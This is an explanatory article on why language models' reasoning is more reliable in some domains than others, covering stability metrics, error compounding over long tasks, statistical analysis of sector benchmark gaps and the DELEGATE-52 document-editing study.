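# Why language model reasoning is more stable in some specialised domains than in others

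## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be stable in a domain?

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large bodies of text and use them to write new text, a fragment at a time. One model can draft a contract, correct code and work through a chemistry problem, but its reliability varies from field to field, often in ways that don't match what people find difficult. Researchers call this uneven profile the "jagged frontier" of AI.

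The same model can edit documents reliably in one field and damage them in another. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes DELEGATE-52, a test in which models edit working documents from 52 fields and then undo each edit, so a perfect editor would end with the original file. Python files degraded by less than 1% on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Across all 52 fields, three leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) damaged about a quarter of the content after 20 edits. Written music was among the fields where models did worse.

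A domain is a field of work or knowledge with its own vocabulary, documents and rules, such as Python programming or music notation. A sector is a broad branch of the economy, such as finance or healthcare, and contains many domains. Healthcare includes both medical billing and reading X-rays, and a model's average score across the sector can hide a large difference between them. In a multi-step task, such as editing a document twenty times, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Models often do such tasks as agents, acting over many turns with tools such as a command line. An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the tools and memory and limits the number of turns.

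### Three kinds of stability

Reasoning stability is how far a model keeps giving correct results when someone repeats a task, rewords it or makes it longer. These are separate properties. Suppose an accountant asks three models for the taxable gain on a sale of shares. Model A gives the right figure in ten tries out of ten, but when the accountant writes "disposal" instead of "sale", which should not change the answer, it leaves out the broker's fee all ten times. It is stable under repetition but not under rewording. Model B is right eight times out of ten under either wording, so it is stable under rewording, but the accountant cannot rely on any single answer. Model C is right every time under both wordings, but when the accountant gives it a year of sixty sales, each of which uses a cost figure left over from the one before, its final total is usually wrong.

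Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat stability under repetition (consistency) and under rewording (robustness) as separate dimensions, and hold that both are independent of raw capability. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successes p̂, compute (2p̂ − 1)², and average over tasks. A task the model gets right half the time scores 0, and Model B's eight out of ten scores 0.36. A task the model fails every time scores a perfect 1. This suits an engineer who wants failures to be predictable, but it means a model can score high on consistency while giving useless answers. They measure robustness to rewording as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Model A would score 0 on this measure and Model B would score 1.

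A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task as done only if all k tries succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but only 25% when all eight tries had to succeed. If every try had the same independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. The higher actual figure suggests that the model completes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, so the 61% average doesn't describe its performance on either group.

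Newer models make far fewer errors on easy questions, but their errors still cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four short questions that most people answer easily, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly, four times each, their average score fell to 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The higher observed score suggests that errors were concentrated in a few families. The 85.8% figure combines the effects of repeating questions and varying them, and some variations change the right answer as well as the wording. The exam also includes only questions that some model had already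 failed, so the drop is a poor guide to easy questions in general.

Stability over length can vary separately from the other two kinds. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) had models find a route through a maze from a list of written facts, picking up keys for locked doors on the way. Putting the facts in random order hardly changed the success rates of the two models they tested for this, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Shuffling is a mild form of rewording, though, and it lowered success more when the list also contained many irrelevant facts. As the route got longer, the success rate of every model they tested fell exponentially towards zero.

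### How small errors grow over a long task

An exponential curve is what one would expect if a model ran the same small risk at every step. Let p be the per-step success rate, the chance that the model gets the next step right when all earlier steps were right. It finishes one step with probability p, two steps with probability p × p, and N steps with probability p^N. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set p^N = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives N × ln(p) = ln(0.5), and so

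N = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

When p is close to 1, this half-success length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Per-step success rate | Success at 10 steps | Success at 50 steps | Success at 300 steps | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | about 0% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 693 steps |

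A model might get 99% of steps right in one domain and 95% in another. On a one-step quiz, its scores differ by four points. On longer problems, the gap in its chance of getting every step right grows to about 54 points near 40 steps. The gap then narrows because the model begins to fail in the better domain too, and by 300 steps it is only five points. Two domains can therefore look alike on a very short test, where the model nearly always succeeds, or on a very long one, where it nearly always fails.

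The 50% threshold is arbitrary. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the task length a model can handle at any required success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per step. A model with p = 0.99 has a half-success length of 69 steps, but someone who needs 80% success can rely on it for only 22 steps, and someone who needs 99% for only one. The same formula applies to the maze results. Ramezanali and colleagues report the route length at which success drops to 1/e, about 37%, which was 85.7 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. These lengths are equivalent to half-success lengths of about 59 steps and 1.1 steps, or per-step success rates of roughly 98.8% and 54%.

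Sinha and colleagues state two assumptions behind the formula: p stays constant and independent from step to step, and the model never corrects a mistake. The first assumption failed in their own experiment. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the task needed no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of error. The researchers then edited the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. One mistake thus made the next more likely, and p fell as the task went on. Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect.

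Data from longer and more realistic work suggest the opposite. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need could explain agents' performance on a set of research-engineering tasks. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis showed that the risk fell over the course of a task for every model. The revised model uses a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k, where T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Setting k = 1 gives the constant rate, but estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. With k = 0.6, an agent has about a 35% chance of success on a task twice as long as T, compared with 25% under the constant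 rate, and about an 84% chance on a task a tenth as long as T, compared with 93%.

The two findings can both be right. The steps in the running-total task were all alike, and correcting a mistake later earned no credit, whereas an agent that writes software can run its code, read the error message and try again. The average risk would also fall with length in a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even if the risk within each task were constant, because the easy tasks keep the success rate up at great lengths.

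Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. Between the shortest and longest tasks, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The two curves crossed, which curves of the form p^N never do, so the longer software tasks must have differed from the shorter ones in something besides the number of steps. p^N is therefore useful for estimating how fast small differences can grow, but it doesn't reliably predict the exact score a model will get in a given domain.

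### Where the differences could come from

Developers train a language model in stages, each of which can strengthen or weaken its reasoning in a domain. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Mid-training continues this prediction on a smaller, selected mixture of data, often with a larger share of code, mathematics or technical writing. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easier to produce in some domains than in others. A computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, but it has no comparable way to check whether a legal memorandum gives sound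 advice.

Pretraining coverage is how much of a domain's text the training data contains and how varied that text is. Familiarity is how closely a task's content and form resemble what the model trained on. A task can be unfamiliar even in a well-covered domain. For example, the data might contain thousands of musical scores in a text format but hardly any case of someone splitting a score into separate parts and merging them again. A task can also be familiar when coverage is poor. Logs from an obscure laboratory instrument may be almost absent from the data, yet look so much like ordinary spreadsheets that a request to sort one is familiar. Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to estimate coverage indirectly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* uses the number of files of each type on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Familiarity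 is even harder to measure, and for most models it remains a hypothesis.

Coverage is the obvious candidate for why a model is steadier in one domain than in another. If it is the main cause, success should rise with the amount and variety of a domain's text, even among otherwise similar domains.

A rival explanation attributes instability to the structure of the domain. In tax law, the classification of one payment can determine which rules apply to ten others, whereas most entries in a glossary are independent of each other. A model may know each rule but lack relational domain knowledge, which is knowledge of how the things in a domain depend on one another. If this explanation is right, the model's reasoning should remain unstable even when the prompt supplies every fact it needs.

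The third possible explanation is emphasis in later training, which is hard to separate from coverage in a domain like Python. Code is plentiful in public text and easy to score automatically, so models should handle it well under either explanation. Domains with a lot of text but little reinforcement learning, or the reverse, are more useful for telling the two apart.

Finally, the tests themselves may make domains look different. Khanal and colleagues graded software tasks by running test programs but accepted approximate matches for web research, because web pages change, so some of the difference between those two domains could come from the grading. Test length can also create a difference in scores. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps in each of two domains would score about 90% if one domain's test took ten steps, and about 61% if the other's took fifty.

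## How much does one model's success differ between sectors?

A leading model's scores in its best and worst sectors are usually 15 to 31 points apart on tests that cover several sectors. Chance alone would produce a good part of that gap, because most of these tests have only a few dozen tasks per sector. Some of the rest comes from how researchers chose and ran the tasks. All the models discussed here came out before autumn 2026.

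### The gaps in the published scores

In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 362 questions about workplace documents from eight sectors, which they call domains. Each sector has its own collection of reports, statistical yearbooks and tables, far too long for any model to read at once. An agent has to search the collection through a command line and answer with a single number. For one finance question, the agent has to find a review of the farming stocks that investment funds hold, identify the animal-protein companies whose own research notes appeared on the same day, calculate each company's forecast profit growth, and report the median. All the models used the same harness, which offers only the command line and stops the agent after 200 turns or an hour.

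The table shows the percentage of questions that the five strongest models answered correctly. The other three models scored between 3% and 11% overall.

| Model | Agriculture, energy | Construction | Business | Education | Finance | Health | Law | Technology | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66 | 69 | 72 | 59 | 41 | 65 | 51 | 49 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | 59 | 38 | 49 | 54 | 53 | 63 | 62 | 55 |
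| GLM-5.1 | 59 | 59 | 38 | 35 | 56 | 50 | 51 | 53 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44 | 55 | 42 | 39 | 46 | 50 | 51 | 47 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 41 | 34 | 47 | 38 | 44 | 31 | 36 | 40 |
| Number of questions | 71 | 29 | 50 | 49 | 39 | 34 | 35 | 55 | 362 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score and the widest spread, from 72% in business to 41% in finance. GPT-5.5 did worst in business, at 38%, and best in law, at 63%.

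To test whether business is simply an easy sector, Guo and colleagues subtracted each model's overall accuracy from its accuracy in each sector. An easy sector should give every model a positive difference, but in business the difference was +13 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −17 for GPT-5.5. They conclude that difficulty depends largely on the pairing of model and domain, so a ranking based on one domain would mislead anyone working in another. Their second example is weaker, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is nine points behind GPT-5.5 overall, beats it in business by only 21 correct answers to 19.

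In *OCCUBENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness across a wider range of jobs. Their 382 tasks cover ten industries. In each task, an agent uses a few tools to do part of a job, such as triaging emergency patients or setting hotel prices. In one delivery task, the vehicle's battery starts at 28% and must never fall below 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged before setting off, but DeepSeek V3.2 drove straight to the address, arrived with 12.5%, and failed.

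None of the 15 models tested led in every industry. GPT-5.2 came first in six of the ten, but Qwen 3.5 Plus beat it by 14 points in commerce. The four models below are strong and weak in quite different industries.

| Model | Average | Two best industries | Two worst industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | Science 94%, business 86% | Commerce 67%, transport 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | Education 84%, science 81% | Transport 60%, healthcare 62% |
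| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | Business 78%, transport 77% | Commerce 53%, science 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 70% | Commerce 81%, healthcare 81% | Transport 55%, education 56% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that Chinese-language training data may help Qwen in consumer fields, though their scores can't test that guess.

Success can differ more between narrow domains than between whole sectors, as it did in the document-editing test DELEGATE-52. In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out written company procedures, such as registering a patient or classifying dangerous goods, in 12 business domains. They tried several models, each with two agent designs. The highest score that any combination of model and design reached in a domain ranged from 57% to 100%. The combination that scored 100% in the easiest domain can have scored at most 57% in the hardest, so a single model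 with the same design had a gap of at least 43 points, assuming the researchers tested it in both.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an earlier baseline from OpenAI, collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and nine sectors of the US economy. Other professionals then compared unlabelled work from each model and a human. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. The strongest models came close to parity with humans in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model had a low win rate in some other sectors.

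In October 2026, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested five open models on the 220 public GDPval tasks (*Joules-to-GDP*, 2026). They grouped the occupations into 13 categories instead of nine sectors. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the human expert most often in personal care and service, which includes work such as preparing travel itineraries. Comparing these results with the earlier ones doesn't give a clean measure of progress by sector, because the researchers changed the grouping and replaced the professional graders with an AI judge. That judge agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons checked.

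### How much of a gap is chance?

A model with the same underlying accuracy of 59% in all eight AGORA sectors would still score higher in some than in others, because each sector has only 29 to 71 questions. The gap between its best and worst sector scores would average about 21 points. The actual gaps were 31 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 25 for GPT-5.5, 24 for GLM-5.1 and 16 for each of the DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek results therefore give no sign of uneven ability, and only Gemini's gap is far above what chance would produce.

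The standard error makes this more precise. It measures how much a score would typically vary if someone drew a fresh set of questions of the same kind. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the gap between two sectors, the formula combines both sources of variation:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 36 of 50 business questions correctly (0.72) and 16 of 39 finance questions (0.41). The gap is 0.31, and its standard error is

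√(0.72 × 0.28/50 + 0.41 × 0.59/39) = √(0.0040 + 0.0062) ≈ 0.10.

The gap is about 3.1 standard errors. If Gemini were equally good in both sectors, a gap at least that large would occur about once in 450 tests.

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 19 of 50 business questions (0.38) and 22 of 35 law questions (0.63). The gap of 0.25 is 2.3 times its standard error, √(0.0047 + 0.0067) ≈ 0.11. If the model were equally successful in both sectors, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 50 tests.

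These odds apply to two sectors picked before seeing any scores. The sectors compared here are each model's best and worst of eight, which makes an unlikely gap much less surprising, because eight sectors form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the probability by the number of pairs. For Gemini this gives 0.0022 × 28 ≈ 0.06, just over the conventional limit of 0.05. For GPT-5.5 it gives 0.02 × 28 ≈ 0.55, so its gap would be unremarkable in a model with no weak sector.

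Bonferroni's correction is slightly too strict when the pairs overlap, as they do here. Tukey's range test, which statisticians use to compare the highest and lowest of several groups, sets the limit at 3.03 standard errors for eight groups. Gemini's gap, at 3.06, just exceeds that limit. Gemini's gap can fairly be called borderline, and GPT-5.5's unproven.

The claim that difficulty depends on the combination of model and domain needs a different test, because it is about whether one model's lead over another changes between sectors. Gemini led GPT-5.5 by 34 points in business and trailed it by 11 to 13 points in finance, law and technology. A chi-squared test of whether the lead is the same in all eight sectors gives a p-value of about 0.015, which is fairly good evidence that it isn't. But that evidence comes almost entirely from business. On the other 312 questions, both models got 179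 right, and the same test without business gives a p-value of about 0.3.

OccuBench has more industries but often fewer tasks in each. The published percentages are consistent with 16 tasks in science and 36 in commerce, so GPT-5.2's 94% in science would be 15 of 16 tasks and its 67% in commerce would be 24 of 36. Ten industries form 45 pairs, so with a Bonferroni correction a gap between two industries must be about 3.3 standard errors to be significant. The gaps between the best and worst industries for the four models in the table are roughly 2.6 or 2.7 standard errors, so no single model's gap reaches that threshold.

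In *SQBench*, Sun (2026) tested 27 model configurations (models with particular settings) on business tasks from four industries. On average, they fully met the requirements in 14% of finance tasks, 18% of industrial tasks, 21% of healthcare tasks and 22% of public administration tasks. Each industry had 15 tasks, five of each of three types, and each configuration tried each task once. Sun warns that with only five tasks of each type per industry, the results "do not establish general differences in industry or task-type difficulty". Averaging over 27 configurations reduces the effect of chance in any one model's results, but they all faced the same 15 finance tasks, so a few unusually hard ones would lower all their scores. GDPval's public set has the same weakness, with about 24 tasks per sector.

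SOP-Bench has 90 to 327 tasks for each procedure, enough to rule out this kind of chance variation. The standard error of a score is at most about five points, far too small to explain a gap of 43 points. But nearly every domain has only one procedure. Testing a model on 90 patients who go through the same registration form gives a precise score for that form, but little information about other work in healthcare. Comparing healthcare with logistics would require many procedures from each.

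### What else the scores could be measuring

Even a gap between sectors that is too large to be due to chance may come from how the test was built. For example, researchers often remove easy tasks, which can affect some sectors much more than others.

Guo and colleagues discarded every question that GPT-5.5 and the two DeepSeek models all answered correctly. To check whether this had biased the test, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 a sample of up to 24 discarded questions per sector. Those models solved 92% and 95% of them, which Guo and colleagues took as a sign that the questions were easy for strong models in general. The sample also shows that the filter removed at least 24 questions each from business, agriculture, construction and education, but only six from finance and none from health, law or technology.

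This matters a great deal for GPT-5.5, because it had by definition solved every discarded question. Putting only 24 of them back would raise its business score from 19 of 50 (38%) to 43 of 74 (58%), closing most of the 25-point gap with law, where it scored 63%. Its two best sectors, law and technology, are among the three where the filter removed nothing. Gemini's gap would remain after the same adjustment. It solved 23 of the 24 business questions in the sample and five of the six finance questions, which would bring its scores to 80% in business and 47% in finance.

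Hu and colleagues also filtered their tasks, dropping those that an agent always or never completed and keeping the hardest version of each remaining task. The resulting scores are useful for telling models apart, but they don't measure how often an agent would succeed at a typical job in transport or business.

Sector labels can also be misleading, because a low score in finance may reflect how hard the finance collection is to search rather than how little a model knows about finance. AGORA's questions mainly require careful searching and arithmetic. It excludes questions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could answer from memory, and graduate researchers with no professional qualification in the fields answered 82.5% of a 40-question sample correctly. The finance collection holds 5,966 documents and 117 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read), while the business collection holds 358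 documents and 22 million tokens.

Collection size affects the scores. When Guo and colleagues put all eight collections into a single folder, GPT-5.5's accuracy on a 104-question subset fell from 55% to 38%, although the questions and the evidence stayed the same. The much larger finance collection could therefore explain some of Gemini's weakness in finance. Size can't fully explain the sector scores, though, since GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both did better in finance than in business.

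File formats are another possible cause. AGORA avoids part of this problem by converting everything to plain text, but GDPval is designed to include the slides, spreadsheets and PDFs of ordinary office work. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that made it check its files, which also raised its win rate by five percentage points. A sector that mostly uses slide decks could therefore look harder for GPT-5 than one that mostly uses plain text, even if both require the same reasoning. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the occupations differ along with the file types, so their data can't separate the effect of file type from that of occupation.

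#### Budgets and agent design

GPT-5.5's most common failure in AGORA was running out of turns, time or space in its context window. This happened on 89 of the 362 questions and accounts for more than half of its 164 wrong answers. The DeepSeek models failed this way on about 1% of questions at most. Guo and colleagues don't break these failures down by sector, but they did rerun the 104-question subset, which has 13 questions from each sector, in two other harnesses.

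| GPT-5.5's correct answers out of 13 | mini-swe-agent (main test) | OpenHands | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Finance | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Law | 8 | 10 | 6 |

GPT-5.5's business score rose from 38% to 77% with OpenHands, making business one of its three best sectors, while law became its worst sector with OpenClaw. Thirteen questions are too few to show which profile is right, but these changes make it hard to conclude that the model itself is weak in business. They also weaken the evidence that success depends on the pairing of model and domain, because that evidence came mostly from the business questions.

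SOP-Bench has a clearer example, because it has more tasks. Nandi and colleagues ran Claude 4 Opus with two agent designs, one that simply called tools and another, known as ReAct, that alternated between written reasoning and tool calls. With simple tool calls, the model completed 92% of patient registration tasks and 45% of aircraft inspection tasks, a gap of 47 points. With ReAct, it completed 100% and 97%, a gap of three points. *One Step at a Time* (2026) explores the related idea that performance on these procedures depends on how specific the instructions are and how the model receives them.

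GPT-5.2's success also varied with how much it reasoned. When Hu and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from none to the maximum, its average on OccuBench rose from 55% to 82%, a gain about as large as the gap between the model's best and worst industries at the setting they used for the main comparison.

#### Simulated workplaces

OccuBench has an additional source of error because a second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the workplace. When an agent calls a tool to list free rooms or assign a nurse, the simulator generates the reply from a description of the situation. This let Hu and colleagues cover jobs that had no public test environment, but the simulator has to model each job well enough to give sensible replies.

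Eight agents completed an average of 68% of tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 63% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and only 29% with GPT-5.2. In an emergency department task, GPT-5.2 as simulator added two empty rooms that were not in the description. Claude Opus 4.6 sensibly put a patient in one of them and failed, because the task required the room that another patient had just left. In another case, the simulator refused a customer's refund because of a deadline that was not in the task.

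The two better simulators ranked the same agent higher in 24 of 28 comparisons, so the overall ranking is fairly robust, but the industry scores are less certain. If Gemini 3 Flash simulates hotel pricing better than train dispatch, agents would fail more often in transport for reasons unrelated to their ability. Hu and colleagues report only overall averages for the other simulators, so their results can't rule this out. They recommend checking a simulator's quality before drawing conclusions from it.

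### Does the best model change from sector to sector?

AGORA and OccuBench both suggest that the best choice of model depends on the sector. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, found that it depends on the sector much less. They used a US government database that divides jobs into about 2,000 work activities, such as "Maintain medical records". For 143 of these, they collected 50 real requests each from public records of chatbot conversations, and for other activities they generated requests with a language model. Ten models answered the requests, and an AI judge compared each answer with one from a reference model, o3-mini.

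The ten models ranked similarly across activities. In 37 of the 143 activities based on real requests, one model had a statistically clear lead, and in 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b. Wan and colleagues then compared 20 activities from that group with 20 others, using generated requests for both. The average rank correlation between the two sets was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Models can rank similarly in two sectors but have very different absolute scores in each. Suppose three models complete 90%, 80% and 70% of tasks in insurance, and 50%, 40% and 30% in logistics. The rank correlation between the sectors is 1, but every model's completion rate is 40 percentage points lower in logistics. A company would pick the same model for both sectors, but it should reach different decisions about whether to let that model work unsupervised.

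Wan and colleagues' scoring method would also hide such a drop. It scores a model by whether its answers are better or worse than o3-mini's. If an activity is hard for all models, o3-mini's answers get worse too, so another model can keep the same score while giving less useful answers. Comparisons with people can also shift when the baseline changes. Zeinali and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 matched or beat experts who had used AI about half as often as it matched or beat experts working alone, although its own work was the same in both comparisons.

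Relative scores can still show where the choice of model matters. The models differed most on instructing or advising people, such as giving technical guidance to colleagues, and least on checking things and keeping records. A cheaper model might do about as well as an expensive one at these last two, though the scores don't show whether either does the job well enough.

The studies still disagree about rankings, since models change places between sectors in AGORA and OccuBench. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. AGORA's five strong models beat its three weak ones in all eight sectors, and the changes of order that Guo and colleagues discuss are among models with closer overall scores. Wan and colleagues tested models ranging from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to o3, and such a wide range makes rankings more stable. Their models were also older than those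 in the other two tests.

The tasks also differ. A chatbot that answers one request can't run out of turns or fail to find what it needs in a folder of 6,000 documents, so some of the failures that reorder AGORA's models could not occur. An AI judge biased towards a certain style of answer would also favour the same models in every activity, making the rankings look more alike than they are. AGORA and OccuBench are more relevant to agents doing long tasks with tools, although their evidence on particular sectors is limited.

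Models may also share some weak sectors. In OccuBench, 13 of the 15 models scored below their own average in transport. Average success across all 15 was lowest in transport, at about 57%, and highest in business, at about 71%. Hu and colleagues suggest that business tasks tend to follow well-documented procedures, while transport tasks involve handling many constraints at once. Zeinali and colleagues likewise report that occupation categories ranked in a broadly similar order for their five models. The 14-point difference between the OccuBench averages is about half the size of the gaps between sectors within each of the four leading models. We would expect this if a single model's gap combined a difficulty common to all models with that model's peculiarities and a good deal of luck.

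The kind of task may matter more than the sector. In SQBench, the average success rate was 11% on quantitative audits and 25% on compliance and risk control, a wider gap than the eight points between the best and worst industries. Of the 27 configurations, 25 did better on compliance than on audits. Each type had only 20 tasks, so Sun's warning applies here too. SQBench has equal numbers of each type in every industry, so the mix of tasks doesn't distort its industry averages. Most tests aren't balanced this way. If a test had mostly audits in finance and mostly compliance checks in public administration, finance would look harder even if the models were equally good at each kind of task in both sectors.

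## Do the gaps between domains widen on longer tasks?

Small gaps between domains usually grow as tasks get longer, sometimes from a few points to more than twenty. The growth is less regular than the p^N model predicts. Models tend to fail suddenly rather than a little at each step, and work that takes a person longer doesn't always take an agent more steps. DELEGATE-52 provides the most direct evidence because it follows the same documents through a long series of edits.

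### Ten round trips through the same document

Microsoft researchers released DELEGATE-52 in April 2026. It has 310 real documents, about six for each of its 52 domains, and each document is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Every document comes with usually five to ten edits, each paired with an edit that reverses it.

For example, the model is first told to split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it is given those files and told to merge them back into a single ledger in date order. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of the entries, the model is told to record that information in a separate file. A program written for ledgers, called a parser, then reads the entries in the original and restored versions and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. A change in spacing should not lower the score, but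 a missing entry or a wrong amount should.

An edit and its inverse make one round trip, or two interactions. The restored ledger, with any errors it contains, becomes the starting point for the next round trip, which uses a different edit. After ten round trips, the model has edited the document 20 times. Its input also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need, as a real office folder might.

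By the end, scores differed widely between domains. Of the 19 models tested, 17 were lossless in Python, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 98% after 20 interactions in only 11 of the 52 domains. The researchers used that score as the threshold for trusting a model with a domain. If GPT 5.4 kept Python intact, as nearly all the models did, the gap between its Python score and its average score across domains grew from about six points after two interactions to 28 after 20.

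Models that score similarly on a short test can also differ widely on a long one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20. The table compares six models' actual scores with the scores they would have had if they had kept losing the same proportion on every round trip. The last two columns give the share of runs with at least one severe failure (a drop of ten points or more in a single round trip).

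| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Score after 20 at a constant rate | Severe failure within 2 interactions | Severe failure within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 | 14% | 55% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 47 | 16% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 | 19% | 61% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 38 | 22% | 69% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 31 | 25% | 80% |
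| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 | 15% | 72% |

Every model kept more of its documents than a constant rate of loss would predict. Kimi K2.5 exceeded the prediction by 25 points but GPT-5 exceeded it by only seven, so a model's result after one round trip was a poor predictor of its result after ten. When the researchers continued to 100 interactions with four of the models, the losses slowed but didn't stop. In that run, GPT 5.4 fell from 73% at 20 interactions to 59% at 100.

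Part of the slowdown comes from repetition. Each document has only five to ten edits, so a run of ten round trips has to reuse some of them, and repeated edits do less harm than new ones. In a separate experiment on 50 domains, GPT 5.4 made the same edit and its inverse ten times and kept 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the edits varied. A long job that repeats one operation may therefore be much safer than an equally long job that involves many different ones.

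Document size gives the clearest example of a small difference growing over a longer task. The researchers took one document in each of five domains, cut it down to several sizes, and asked GPT 5.4 to make the same edits at every size. After two interactions, it scored 97% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90% on documents of about 10,000. After 20 interactions, the scores were 91% and 60%, so the gap had grown from seven points to more than 30. Domains whose real documents are long could therefore show larger gaps in practice than in DELEGATE-52, where most documents are below 5,000 tokens.

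### A few severe failures cause most of the loss

In an individual run, the score usually stays almost unchanged for several round trips and then drops by 10 to 30 points or more in one. The average falls mainly because of these severe failures, not because of slight damage on every trip. They account for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and a larger share of every other model's.

Few documents therefore score near GPT 5.4's average of 71.5%, and a single document is more likely to come back either nearly intact or badly damaged. In 45% of its runs, GPT 5.4 had no severe failures. In the rest, such failures lowered the score by an average of about 48 points per document.

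Severe failures also explain why the scores of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 diverged. GPT-5 had slightly fewer of them in the first round trip, but by the tenth they had affected 72% of its runs, compared with 61% of Kimi's. They also lowered GPT-5's score by more, about 71 points per affected run compared with about 61 for Kimi.

The risk of a first severe failure fell as the runs went on. GPT 5.4 had a 14% chance of a severe failure in the first round trip. If that rate had held, 78% of its runs would have had one by the tenth, but only 55% did. The documents still intact late in a run were probably the easier ones, and reused edits would also lower the risk.

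The kind of damage changes as models improve. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, 70% to 73% of the loss came from deleted content. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, only 22% to 27% came from deletion, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong. Missing entries make a ledger shorter, but altered amounts don't, so a person checking a stronger model's work has to read more closely.

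Models have still improved quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4 kept 71.5% in March 2026. Stronger models mainly have fewer severe failures and have them later. GPT-4o had a severe failure on the first round trip in 77% of runs.

### Which documents survive, and whether tools help

To find out what makes a document easy to edit, the researchers measured five features of each document and compared them with GPT 5.2's scores on single round trips. They expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

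Models scored higher on documents with more repeated five-word sequences (d = 0.26), more numbers (0.16), or more punctuation, brackets and other symbols (0.12). They scored lower on documents that read more like ordinary prose (−0.26) and on those with a more varied vocabulary, though the vocabulary result could be due to chance. Models did better on Python and database schemas than on recipes and fiction. They also did well on chess games and molecule files, which repeat the same notation line after line. Transit timetables and textile patterns, which have many words that occur only once, were harder.

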